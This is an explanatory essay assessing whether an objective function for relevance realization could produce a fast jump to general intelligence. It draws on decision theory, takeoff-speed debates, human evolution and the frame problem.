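# Can an objective function for choosing decision parameters trigger a fast jump to general intelligence? The argument and its weak points

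## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with human-level competence across most cognitive tasks, including tasks that nobody prepared it for. Narrow AI, such as a chess program or a spam filter, may beat every human at one task but can do nothing else. Researchers disagree about what separates the two and how quickly the gap could close. One conjecture is that narrow systems lack a way to work out which considerations matter in a decision, and that an objective function that trained this ability would produce general intelligence very quickly.

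An objective function is a rule that scores each output or behaviour, and training or search aims to raise that score. *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, a post about hypothetical, very powerful optimisers, uses the term only for a function that somebody has explicitly coded. This restriction is useful because almost anything can look as if it has a goal.

A decision parameter is a variable, weight or criterion that a decision-maker takes into account when comparing options. For example, a tenant might be choosing between a flat that costs 900 a month and is 50 minutes from work, and one that costs 1,050 and is 20 minutes away. Over 20 working days, the second flat saves 20 hours of travel. A tenant who values an hour at 10 should take the second flat, because the time saved is worth 200 and the extra rent is 150. A tenant who values an hour at 5 should take the first. The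 decision parameters are rent, travel time and the value of an hour. The objective function is the monthly cost, which is rent plus the value of the time spent travelling, and a lower cost is a better score. A spreadsheet can calculate this, but if the second flat is above a nightclub, the score won't reflect the noise unless somebody adds a column for it.

### Five premises

No single published work appears to make the whole argument. The version below is a reconstruction from parts that different people have put forward for different purposes, and none of those people is responsible for the combined argument.

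1. Narrow systems fail outside their domain because people choose for them what to consider.
2. Making that choice is one skill, and a machine can learn it.
3. Some objective function can train the skill.
4. The skill works in every domain once a system has it.
5. The other components of general intelligence already exist, so general ability follows quickly.

The blog post *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* uses chess to support the first premise. An official who writes down a game records the moves and leaves out whether the pieces were wood or plastic and who coughed. A program trained on such records gets data from which a human has already removed nearly everything irrelevant. In video of the same games, by the post's guess, noise would outweigh useful information by a million to one or more. To show how little of even the cleaned-up data bears on winning, the post also compares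 several gigabytes of recorded games with Stockfish, a top chess program that fits in 3–4 megabytes. That comparison somewhat overstates the point, because Stockfish gets much of its strength from searching through positions during play.

Language models fit premise 1 less well. Nobody hand-picks the variables for a system that trains on a large share of the written internet, and such systems work in many domains. The post counts this lack of selection against them, because a model that learns to predict every pattern in its data learns bad chess along with good chess. That may be right, but it is an objection to wasteful learning and doesn't show the failure that premise 1 is about.

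Premise 2 draws most on the work of the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, who calls the skill relevance realization. People face far more information than they can process, yet they manage to attend to the little that bears on their problem. In a lecture, *Ep. 28 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis Convergence To Relevance Realization*, Vervaeke argues that many lines of research point to this skill as what makes people generally intelligent. A student thesis, *Relevance Realization as a Solution to the Frame Problem*, applies the idea to machines and argues that we lack AGI mainly because nobody has solved the frame problem, which is roughly how a system can tell which facts it may ignore. Two arguments from human evolution would also support the premise if they held up. One is that our ancestors developed a single general algorithm, and the other is that they developed an ability to learn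 strategically.

This kind of convergence is good evidence that relevance is involved in all kinds of thinking, but much weaker evidence that a single mechanism produces it. A doctor who knows which symptom matters and a lawyer who knows which clause matters may share little beyond the word "relevance".

The essay *AGI and Free Will* comes closest to premise 3. It claims that "an objective function of intelligence" would be the most valuable thing on Earth, worth trillions of dollars, because today's computing power makes it enough to write down what you want in a usable form and run gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's internal numbers to improve its score. It then retracts most of this, arguing that nobody can write the function objectively because what counts as intelligent depends on human value judgments. The AI researcher François Chollet has proposed a more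 technical version of the same idea, which is to optimise a formal measure of intelligence. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) rejects the idea entirely, arguing that no algorithm can fully capture how living things find out what is relevant. Vervaeke, whose work gives premise 2 its main support, co-wrote that paper and so thinks premise 3 is false.

The no-free-lunch theorem is a possible objection to premise 4. Blake Richards appeals to it in a podcast argument that *Response to Blake Richards* quotes and answers. According to the theorem, no learning algorithm outperforms all others across all tasks, so every algorithm is bad at something or mediocre at everything. Richards grants that the proof covers all possible tasks. These include tasks in worlds where the past is no guide to the future, and nobody needs a skill that works there. If the premise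 is limited to tasks that arise in the actual world, the theorem doesn't apply to it. Whether the premise is true of those tasks then depends on transfer, meaning improvement on one kind of task from training on another.

The most direct link between relevance and AGI comes from robotics. *Relevance-driven Decision Making for Safer and More Efficient Human Robot Collaboration* (2024) claims that its method of computing relevance has advantages "leading robots toward Artificial General Intelligence". The paper makes this claim in passing, while comparing its method with older work on attention, and offers little other support for premise 5.

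### Three readings of "choosing decision parameters"

The phrase covers at least three jobs. In the flat example, someone has to select the variables (whether noise belongs on the list), set the weights (how much rent an hour of travel is worth) and choose the goal (saving money, sleeping well or living near friends).

Setting weights is the most routine of the three jobs for a machine. Training a neural network adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, also called weights, which together determine how strongly each input affects the output. Giving a variable a weight of zero amounts to dropping it, so the first two jobs overlap for variables already on the list. They remain separate for the nightclub, because adjusting existing weights cannot add a variable that is missing from the list.

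Choosing the goal is a different kind of problem. KDnuggets' *The Hard Problems AI Can’t (Yet) Touch* (2016) points out that both supervised learning (training on labelled examples) and reinforcement learning (training on rewards) assume that someone already knows what single quantity the system should maximize. In chess, that quantity can be winning, but in many real settings, the article says, no one can state what it should be. An objective function for training a system to choose goals would have to score those goals, and the standard it used would then be the real goal, which someone would still have to pick.

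This matters because the argument can use one reading in one premise and a different reading in another. People choose the variables, weights and goals of a narrow system, so premise 1 sounds right on any reading. Premise 3 is plausible for variables and weights but close to circular for goals. If premise 1 is read broadly and premise 3 narrowly, the argument shows how a machine might learn to pick its variables, but people still choose its goal.

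### What a variable is worth

Even on the first reading, the job is hard because there are so many possible subsets of variables. With 30 candidates, each either included or left out, there are 2^30 subsets, or about 1.07 billion. Testing one per second would take 34 years, and adding a 31st candidate would double that.

Decision theory has an exact measure of whether a variable deserves attention. The value of information is the expected gain from learning a variable before choosing:

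VOI(X) = E_x[max_a E(U | a, x)] − max_a E(U | a)

Here X is the variable, x a value it might take, a an available action, and U the utility, a number for how good the outcome is. The first term is the average utility for someone who learns X before choosing the best action. The second is the best average utility for someone who must choose without knowing X. The difference can't be negative if learning X doesn't itself reduce utility, because a decision-maker can always ignore the information. It is zero whenever the same action is best for every x.

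Suppose a lender earns 10 when a borrower repays and loses 50 when a borrower defaults. Some variable, such as whether the applicant has missed a bill in the past year, splits applicants into two equal groups with default risks of 5% and 35%. Without the variable, the lender sees a 20% risk for every applicant. A loan then brings 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 on average, so the lender refuses everyone and makes nothing. With the variable, a loan to the safer group brings an average of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7, and a loan to the riskier group loses an average of 11. The lender then lends only to the safer group and makes an average of 3.5 per applicant, which is the value of the variable.

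Now change only the cost of a default.

| Loss on a default | Average from lending to all | From the 5% group | From the 35% group | Value of the variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 9.25 | 4.75 | 0 |
| 50 | −2 | 7 | −11 | 3.5 |
| 200 | −32 | −0.5 | −63.5 | 0 |

When a default costs 5, lending to either group is profitable, so the lender should approve everyone. When it costs 200, lending to either group loses money, so the lender should approve no one. In both cases the missed bill predicts default as well as before but doesn't change what the lender should do. Knowing about the missed bill has positive value only when a default costs between about 18.6 and 190.

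So relevance is relative to a utility function, and related definitions treat it similarly. In *Relevance for Human Robot Collaboration* (2024), the relevance of an object in a scene is the probability that it is relevant given the human's objective, and all objects above a threshold go into the relevant set. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) is stricter and counts an observation as relevant only if the system needs it to act optimally and no alternative would suffice. If either of two sensors would be enough, neither is relevant in this sense. Jaeger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing relevance with evolutionary fitness. They hold that no factor is relevant in every situation, just as no trait makes an organism fit in every environment.

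*Quantifying Relevance in Learning and Inference* (2022), part of a dissenting line of work, acknowledges that all existing theories of learning write the task into the objective function, but it proposes an intrinsic notion of relevance that ranks datasets and representations regardless of the task. Such a measure could help decide which data to keep when nobody yet knows the question. It can't replace the utility function, though. The statistics of the missed bill are identical in all three rows of the table, so a measure based on the data alone must give the same verdict for each row, even though the correct verdicts differ.

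In one respect, this makes premise 3 easy to satisfy. A system trained on the lender's profit will tend to learn to use the missed bill when doing so raises profit. The score on the final decision is enough, without a special objective for relevance. But this training requires a profit figure and data that already include the missed bill. Even to use the formula, the lender must know the 5% and the 35% before deciding whether to ask. Such an objective can train selection from a list within one domain, but the conjecture requires it to train selection in domains where nobody has supplied the list or the profit figure.

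The values of individual variables also don't add up to the value of knowing them together, which makes the search harder than the counting suggests. Suppose half of all borrowers are paid weekly and half monthly, and, independently, half the loans fall due weekly and half monthly. The default risk is 5% when the two schedules match and 35% when they don't, and a default costs 50. Learning only one schedule leaves the risk at 20%, so each alone is worth nothing. Together they are worth 3.5, but a system that screened variables one at a time would discard both.

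Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026), in *Realize What Matters*, illustrate the same trap with Bram Stoker's *Dracula*, a novel made up of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings. The task is to list everyone Dracula killed on the voyage to England and during his stay there. One cutting reports an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's helm, which looks like background detail. In the last entry of the ship's log, the captain plans to tie his hands to the wheel. A reader needs both documents to identify the corpse as the captain, and further accounts to attribute his death to Dracula. All nine rival systems the team tested missed the deaths aboard the ship.

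### A jump to general intelligence, or a jump beyond it

Most writing about the speed of AI progress measures a different period from the one "quickly" describes in premise 5. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* defines takeoff as the process in which an AGI goes from some threshold, often human level, to superintelligence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long that takes. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, lists his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days).

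The conjecture concerns the stretch before that, from narrow ability to general ability. A fast jump covers this stretch within days to months and lands far above the earlier trend. Fast progress to general ability and fast progress after it can each happen without the other. A system might become general in a month and then improve only as fast as its engineers could manage. Or decades of gradual work might produce a general system that then improves rapidly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes AI better. Evidence that one stretch would be fast is therefore not automatically evidence that the other would be.

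AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defines takeoff speed by world output, which avoids measuring intelligence. Takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be a shock. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* criticizes the term for this reason and prefers "smooth" and "sharp". Changes in output also may not match changes in the technology. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually while remaining a small part of the economy until just before it becomes transformative, and output would then jump without any jump in the technology. Output figures might also miss a fast jump for a while if a system became general in a laboratory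 and nobody had deployed it yet.

Definitions of general intelligence also vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, defines AGI mainly as the ability to perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. It cites a survey of AI researchers that gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which requires deployment as well as ability. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* raises a deeper worry that calling systems narrow, general or superhuman assumes they can all be ranked on a single scale. If there is no such scale, a system could improve suddenly in some abilities but not in others, and it would be unclear whether it had jumped to general intelligence.

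The closest published argument to premise 5 is in Bostrom's book. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on the relevant chapter, gives his equation, in which the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power (the effort going into the problem) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). Bostrom suggests that recalcitrance could be very low if a single last key insight arrives when much else is ready. The conjecture is more or less the same idea, with "an objective function for choosing decision parameters" as the key insight, although Bostrom was asking about growth from human level upward.

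Commenters on the post criticize the idea. One grants that a last insight is conceivable, but objects that this seems rarely to happen on a large scale and that the same story could be told about any project. Another asks why the resources for a sudden gain would still be unused. If an AI can learn a lot by reading the whole internet, its less capable predecessors would surely have read most of it already.

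The conjecture has a better answer here than most, which is that knowledge, memory and computing power could go unused because a system that can't tell what matters can't use them. But this answer works only if the missing skill is close to all-or-nothing, and Christiano (2018) gives a general reason to doubt that. He argues in *Takeoff speeds* that it is easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than to do the thing itself, so a slightly worse AGI should come first. By the same reasoning, someone should find a mediocre objective for relevance before anyone finds a good one, and get a system somewhat more general than the one before it.

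The results in *Dracula* look more like that. Theologitis and colleagues built a system in which a language model reads every document twice, the second time with summaries of all the others, and notes what each contributes to the question. The system then organises the material into tables, graphs or whatever else suits the task, and a code-writing agent works out the answer. It beat the strongest rival by 19.88 percentage points on one benchmark of large document collections and by 8.42 on another. The system also beat every rival running on a 35-billion-parameter model while using only a 9-billion-parameter model on the first benchmark and a 4-billion-parameter model on the second.

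That is decent support for the idea behind premise 5, since the language models already existed and better selection improved their results. However, the improvement was incremental and did not come from a new objective function. The tables and the code also contributed some of the improvement. And every task came with a question, so the system never had to choose one.

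## Human evolution as a precedent for a sudden gain in generality

Chimpanzees and humans share an ancestor that lived perhaps six million years ago. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains but have much the same parts. Yet humans run power stations, while chimpanzees crack nuts with stones. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes this contrast as the usual evidence for discontinuous progress in AI. If a few biological changes turned an ape into a species that does science, a few changes to a machine might have a similar effect.

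Human evolution is the conjecture's best precedent, because no other lineage has reached intelligence as general as ours. It could support premise 2, that choosing what to consider is a single learnable skill, and premise 5, that generality follows quickly once a system has that skill. But it supports them only if our ancestors gained better judgment about what matters, and most people who use the analogy have a different gain in mind.

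### Knowing what to learn

The version closest to the conjecture is Gloor's (2019) answer on the LessWrong forum, in *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?*. Someone had asked whether anyone had rebutted Christiano and AI Impacts' case against sudden progress, and Gloor replied with some intuitions that he had never run past anyone. One was a candidate for the missing ingredient, which he called "knowing how to learn strategically".

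Gloor first distinguishes what people can do at their peak from what they could have learned. A Stone Age baby raised today with good food and schools might well become an ordinary adult, but the same baby raised in the Stone Age would have learned almost nothing of use in a modern office. The baby's potential is similar in both cases, and the surrounding culture makes the difference.

However, culture only helps a learner who can tell good ideas from bad ones. Gloor thinks a system that absorbed the entire internet without this ability would achieve little. A system slightly above some threshold might read selectively, pick up better ways of learning as it reads, and use them to choose what to read next. He compares two fifth-grade children who score 100% and 95% on their tests. The higher scorer is slightly more curious and slightly better at judging which books are worth reading. By the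 end of university, that child is an expert in several subjects, while the other's intellectual skills are mostly useless.

Gloor then imagines copying his mind at age 12 and giving the copies 1,000 subjective years with the internet, without ageing, to produce useful research. He expects them to fail. He thinks copies of him at 19 would probably fail too, but might succeed spectacularly. He doubts that the change between those ages has to be gradual. Success might depend on being able to plan flexibly, divide the work sensibly and reconsider an approach that isn't working, and perhaps a group either has that ability or doesn't.

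It is hard to explain how evolution, which usually works in small steps, could produce an on/off ability. Gloor speculates that culture contributed and that natural selection favoured individuals who could pick up complex strategies from their surroundings. Learners who started with a few of the right ideas would then have converged on the best general strategies.

He also considers why self-improvement books rarely transform anyone if learning how to learn is so valuable. He answers that most readers have already absorbed the advice from other people, and that the scarce skill is finding useful information among the useless, which a book of selected advice doesn't train. An AI that had just crossed the threshold would not have absorbed the advice from others, so it might gain far more from reading it. This argument was more plausible in 2019 than it is now, because today's language models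 have already trained on a great deal of published advice about learning.

Gloor's skill is very close to the one in premise 2, but compounding alone doesn't make it an on/off skill. Suppose two learners start with the same amount of useful knowledge, and it grows by 10% a year for one and 12% for the other. After 20 years the second has 1.4 times as much as the first. After 1,000 years, if growth could continue that long, the second would have about 67 million times as much. A learner at 11% would have about 8,500 times as much as the slowest, so every intermediate level of skill still gives an intermediate result.

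A threshold requires a process that dies out below some level of skill and sustains itself above it. Suppose each good idea leads a learner to *k* further good ideas on average. If *k* is below 1, one good idea leads to an average of 1/(1 − *k*) ideas in total, counting itself. That is 10 ideas when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Above 1, the expected total has no limit. Slightly better judgment about what to read could therefore let a learner who always stalled keep going. Nobody has measured *k* for people or shown that it rose past 1 in our ancestors.

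Gloor has a fallback argument that doesn't require a threshold. If ability rises steeply enough with computing power and ideas, and developers train a leading system only every two months or so, each new system could be far ahead of the last even on a smooth curve. That would serve the conjecture almost as well as a real discontinuity, but Gloor would still have to explain why the curve would be so steep.

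### Yudkowsky's small addition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of the fast-takeoff view, makes the analogy most forcefully. Responding to Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he argues that selection for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans produced brains that could also build a nuclear plant, even though humans were never selected for metallurgy. He reasons that natural selection adds genes too slowly to have added many since the split from chimpanzees, so some modest addition must have made humans capable in a great many domains at once.

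As an illustration, Yudkowsky suggests that chimpanzees already have perception, a library of concepts and memory for events and skills, and that adding reflection to these gives you a human. Developers who found the machine equivalent could then, for example, give it 100 times the hardware and run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast, which evolution couldn't do. This argument has the same structure as premise 5, with reflection in place of relevance.

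Yudkowsky thinks that even if a slightly worse AGI comes first, as Christiano expects, it may have almost none of the better one's effect. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human impact on the world. His other example is the first nuclear reactor. An hour before the reaction became self-sustaining, the pile was nearly critical but wasn't good for much. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 others, one neutron produces about 1,000 in total. At 1.001, the reaction grows until something stops it.

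That is the same arithmetic as for Gloor's reader, and it shows that small improvements can have sudden effects, but not that general intelligence works this way. Physicists could measure how close the pile was to criticality as they stacked it, whereas AI researchers have no agreed measure of how close a system is to generality.

*Why I Think Abrupt AI Takeoff* argues that the ability to generalise is "lumpy", so a small input could carry a system over the threshold for takeoff, and tries to support this with evidence from machine learning. One example is grokking, in which a neural network that has memorised its training examples later begins to get new ones right, apparently all at once. A commenter objects that the change looks abrupt only because the graphs use a logarithmic scale for training time, which compresses the later part of training. The commenter thinks the improvement starts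 about 3% of the way through training and is not very sudden.

### An algorithm nobody has found

The most detailed recent case is *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), in which Steven Byrnes says he thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models lack. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he regards as roughly one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for the whole brain have to fit in the genome, and they changed little after the split from chimpanzees. Humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design. Byrnes concludes that a powerful, compact learning algorithm exists and that someone could find it.

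Byrnes thinks nobody will need to do research to adapt AI to each new kind of work. An ordinary human brain can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours, and he thinks a copy of a future AGI could do the same. Most people who expect AGI have a less radical view and usually picture people or AI systems doing this research. Byrnes's view is a particularly strong form of premise 4, that the skill works in every domain.

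Byrnes answers several objections, including that somebody would already have found anything so valuable. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but gives examples of ideas that could have come earlier, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, and its eventual proof might look elegant in hindsight.

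Following Christiano's way of thinking, one could also object that speed, scale and copying can all compensate for a weaker algorithm, so developers should already be using them before they reach human level, leaving no reserve for a jump afterwards. Byrnes replies that progress can be slow only if a bottleneck slows it down. He can't think of one that would leave the system impressive enough to look like a path to AGI, yet hold it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work.

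Byrnes's reason is that language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which brings quick gains up to a limit. A brain-like system would have to reach human understanding from scratch, and he expects whatever got it that far to take it further. He guesses that it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from a system that is clearly relevant to AGI to superintelligence. The calendar time from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would be zero to two years. Training might need only one gaming graphics card and a couple of weeks.

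These numbers depend on claims that Byrnes mostly doesn't defend in the essay. He declines to argue there for his claim that language models will never reach superintelligence, and he refers readers elsewhere for his reasoning about computing power. The genome is also a looser limit than it sounds, because its roughly three billion letters, at two bits each, can hold about 750 megabytes, enough for a great many separate tricks.

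The cortex also fits the chimpanzee analogy badly, because chimpanzees and even mice have one. If the cortical algorithm is the core of intelligence, mammals had it for a very long time before any of them developed general intelligence like that of humans. Byrnes can reply that a mouse has too few neurons and that adding hardware is much faster than evolving a larger skull. That is reasonable, but it means that scale matters as well as the algorithm, so finding the algorithm needn't bring generality at once. His missing piece is also a learning method, which could pursue many different objectives, whereas the conjecture needs an objective function.

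### What evolution selected for

Christiano, whom Ngo quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, objects that nothing in chimpanzee evolution selected strongly for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. The tasks a chimpanzee faces overlap only slightly with the abilities that later made humans powerful, so it shouldn't surprise us if a simple change would make chimpanzees much better at those abilities. Evolution can't select for traits because they will help distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even though their group gains a great deal.

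AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all the time, so any trait that makes systems more useful should appear as soon as developers can produce it, in a weak form at first. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that, by the same reasoning, if someone had selected for human-like success all along, they should have been able to make agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat worse.

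Yudkowsky agrees that the path to generality should look at least somewhat different when people aim for it, and he described GPT-3, an early large language model, as having a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". But he thinks Christiano is too quick to conclude from the different circumstances that progress will be smooth. Humans still show that some designs generalize to many domains at once, and AI developers could stumble on one.

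His inference is fair as a claim about what is possible. But wide, shallow generality in a language model is much closer to what we would expect from Christiano's argument than to an all-or-nothing ability.

Ngo tests Christiano's objection by asking why no other animal has advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching. He assigns probabilities to three explanations: these skills aren't very useful until a species is close to human level in other respects (40%), evolution didn't directly select for them (45%), or they are too complex for other animals to acquire (15%). Christiano's objection fits the second explanation best. Under the other two, a sharp gain could occur even with deliberate optimisation.

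One reason culture might become useful abruptly is that a modest gain in copying accuracy can make a skill last much longer. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about 10 learners before somebody gets it wrong. At 95%, it passes through about 20, which gives people twice as long to improve it. But some skills are much easier to copy than others. For example, catching a fish is easier to imitate than building a house. As accuracy improved, skills could have become transmissible one after another, so the number of skills people could pass on might have grown fairly smoothly.

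Ngo also doubts that developers will select for the right things. He gives only a 30% chance that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years, for example. Even when developers know what ability they want, they may be unable to specify it in training, so they train on whatever is easy to measure and hope that the results generalise. The ability they wanted could then lag behind, much as culture did in apes.

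This gives the conjecture its best answer to Christiano. Judging relevance may be a valuable ability that no current AI objective rewards directly, as culture was for chimpanzees. Ordinary training does reward it indirectly, though, as in the lender example. The reply also conflicts with premise 3 if the objective is very hard to write down. That difficulty would explain why nobody has used the objective, but premise 3 requires somebody to write it down. The argument works best if the objective is hard to think of but easy to use.

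### Culture and the learning that died with each generation

Another objection is that changes in individual brains were not the main cause of the human gain in generality. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the gap in understanding and technology between modern humans and chimpanzees is, in an important sense, a step from zero to one that cannot be repeated. One of the differences he names is symbolic language. A species can first acquire it only once, and AI systems start past that step because they learn from human writing.

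There is good evidence that culture matters this much. Humans 100,000 years ago had more or less the same brains as we do, but they made stone tools. Still, culture can't be the whole explanation, because psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes and none learned to talk like a human child. Something in the human brain lets people use culture. The ability Gloor describes, to sort good ideas from bad ones, could be part of it, and so could a talent for imitation or a larger memory.

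In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) turns the point about culture into an argument about wasted computation. ("Sharp left turn" means a sudden, broad gain in AI capability.) Animals learn throughout their lives, but in Pope's account nearly all of that learning disappears when they die, leaving only slight changes in the species' genes. Human culture saved a fraction of what each generation learned, and even a tiny fraction was a huge improvement.

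His estimate assumes that a brain makes two learning updates per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while genes go through only one round of change. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in the culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. Treating one brain update as equal to one step of evolution is crude, but the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of 1,000.

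Pope argues that AI training has no comparable waste to recover. Developers put most of their computing power into one large run, rather than training millions of small models for billions of steps each and then throwing them all away to make one adjustment. They do usually train each new model from scratch. But if each generation used ten times as much computation as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest, so even perfect reuse of their training would save little.

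He also points to meta-learning, which trains a system on how to learn and is the closest thing in machine learning to Gloor's missing ingredient. One method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, used between 10 and 40 times as much computation on its inner learning process as on the outer one. Later work removed almost all of the inner process and got about the same performance. This weakens the case that learning to learn is the missing ingredient, although the result concerns only one method.

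In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that explaining one jump doesn't make evolution irrelevant as evidence, and that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. Pope replies that two situations can look alike but have completely distinct causes, in which case one is no evidence about the other. Mowshowitz is probably right that "no evidence" is too strong, since Pope's explanation may be incomplete. Many animals pass on learned behaviour, so death never erased everything they learned. But if Pope is even mostly right, the analogy is much weaker.

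Byrnes is confident in a sharp takeoff, but in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* he says he doesn't think evolution is a great analogy for AGI either. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes his alternative, in which an imaginary designer called Ev sets up the first humans and then leaves for 100,000 years. In this picture, how long a capable learner runs without supervision matters more than the waste between generations.

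Pope thinks a fast takeoff could come from AI systems that do AI research, or from systems that deliberately seek out the training data they need to gain useful abilities. The second possibility is close to the conjecture, because such a system would have to judge what is worth learning. Pope expects either process to produce a smaller relative jump than culture did. He also attributes the breadth of human ability to a steady expansion of what people had to learn from, part of which we call science. Similarly, a system that chose its data well would still have to collect it.

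### How often technologies jump

Human evolution is one precedent for sudden progress, and technology offers many others. AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes a measure of progress well above the level expected from past progress, and it expresses the size in years of progress at the earlier rate. For instance, one record of chess programs' strength shows a discontinuity in 2007 of a little over five years. Discontinuities of more than about ten years seem to be rare on measures that people care about. At the time of this analysis, AI Impacts had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases, though its search was incomplete.

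The count leaves out measures that start from zero. The first scooter of a new brand takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress but unimportant. A defender of the conjecture might say that real skill at choosing decision parameters would also start from zero. AI Impacts answers this kind of argument by saying that a new trait probably isn't very important unless it shows up in some broader measure that people already track, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

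AI Impacts discusses the human case under the heading "hominid variation". It finds the argument weak, partly for Christiano's reason and partly because human success may come from groups that share innovations. Its researchers say the argument could become compelling if individual humans proved radically better than apes at particular mental abilities, and if evolution was plausibly optimising for those abilities, at least indirectly. It would also help to know how much of human success comes from individual ability, and how brain size relates to particular skills.

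The "one algorithm" argument is closer to the conjecture. If intelligence is conceptually simple, people might discover it in very few steps, each of which would be a large advance. AI Impacts replies that society has invented many simple things, yet discontinuities have been rare. Its researchers would change their minds if they had strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps that earlier searches missed. They also point out that the algorithm might already exist as deep learning. Further progress would then depend mostly on hardware, which would traditionally suggest continuous progress.

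The base rate is a sensible starting point, but AI may not be a typical technology. Ngo notes that people design most machines in detail, whereas an optimiser does most of the design of a neural network, and that computing power keeps growing. If more computing power makes a new idea more valuable, the idea will cause a bigger jump the later it arrives. An overlooked objective for relevance could be such an idea. Ngo's analysis moved him only slightly towards very fast takeoff.

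### From evolutionary time to calendar time

Human evolution offers an existence proof for premise 2. One kind of brain can learn chemistry, law and sailing without a redesign, so broad competence doesn't require a separate biological mechanism for each subject. But this doesn't show that a single skill of choosing what matters explains the breadth. Gloor credits strategic learning, Yudkowsky suggests reflection and Vinding emphasises language, and the archaeological record alone is unlikely to settle who is right. If several abilities improved together, training just one of them might achieve little.

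Human evolution gives premise 5 a little more support. Ngo and Yudkowsky both think chimpanzees already had much of what general intelligence needs, so the idea of a nearly complete system with one critical gap isn't absurd. But finding out whether today's AI systems are in that position requires evidence about those systems.

The precedent is nearly useless for predicting timing, because there is no agreed way to convert evolutionary time into research time. Yudkowsky notes that people went from being mediocre at improving their mental systems to building AI in about 10,000 years, which is very short on an evolutionary timescale. He takes the equivalent for AI progress to be a month, or possibly an hour.

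AI research has existed as a named field for about 70 years. Ten thousand years is about 0.17% of the time since the human lineage split from chimpanzees, and the same share of 70 years is six weeks. Measured from the first animals with nervous systems, perhaps 600 million years ago, the equivalent is about ten hours. The choice of starting point changes the answer a hundredfold, and biology gives no basis for deciding which one corresponds to the start of AI research. Byrnes's estimate of up to two years avoids this problem because he bases it on guesses about research effort and training runs, not on evolutionary dates.

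## The frame problem: can relevance be computed at all?

Human brains somehow pick out what matters, so the skill in premise 2 exists. AI researchers first encountered a much smaller version of the problem of giving machines this skill. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a plan would reach its goal. Its designers would have to specify what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes, and McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem.

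The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a robot that paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The program has one rule about how painting changes colour and another about how moving changes position. It can prove that the object is now in the garden but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes a change of colour during the move. The designers can add a rule that moving preserves colour, but they need a similar rule for almost every pairing of an action with a property. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that means nearly 100,000 rules about which properties an action leaves unchanged.

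It would be much better to have a single default assumption that nothing changes unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic can't express this default, because adding a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. The conclusion that an object's color hasn't changed has to be canceled if the robot drops the object into a pot of paint. Researchers spent years developing logics that allow such exceptions, and according to the encyclopedia, the narrow problem is more or less solved.

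### Three robots and a bomb

Philosophers borrowed the name for a harder problem. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Daniel Dennett imagines a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon, in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot had that fact in memory but didn't infer that the bomb would come out with the battery. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and has started on a proof about the wheels, when the bomb explodes. The third robot labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb explodes.

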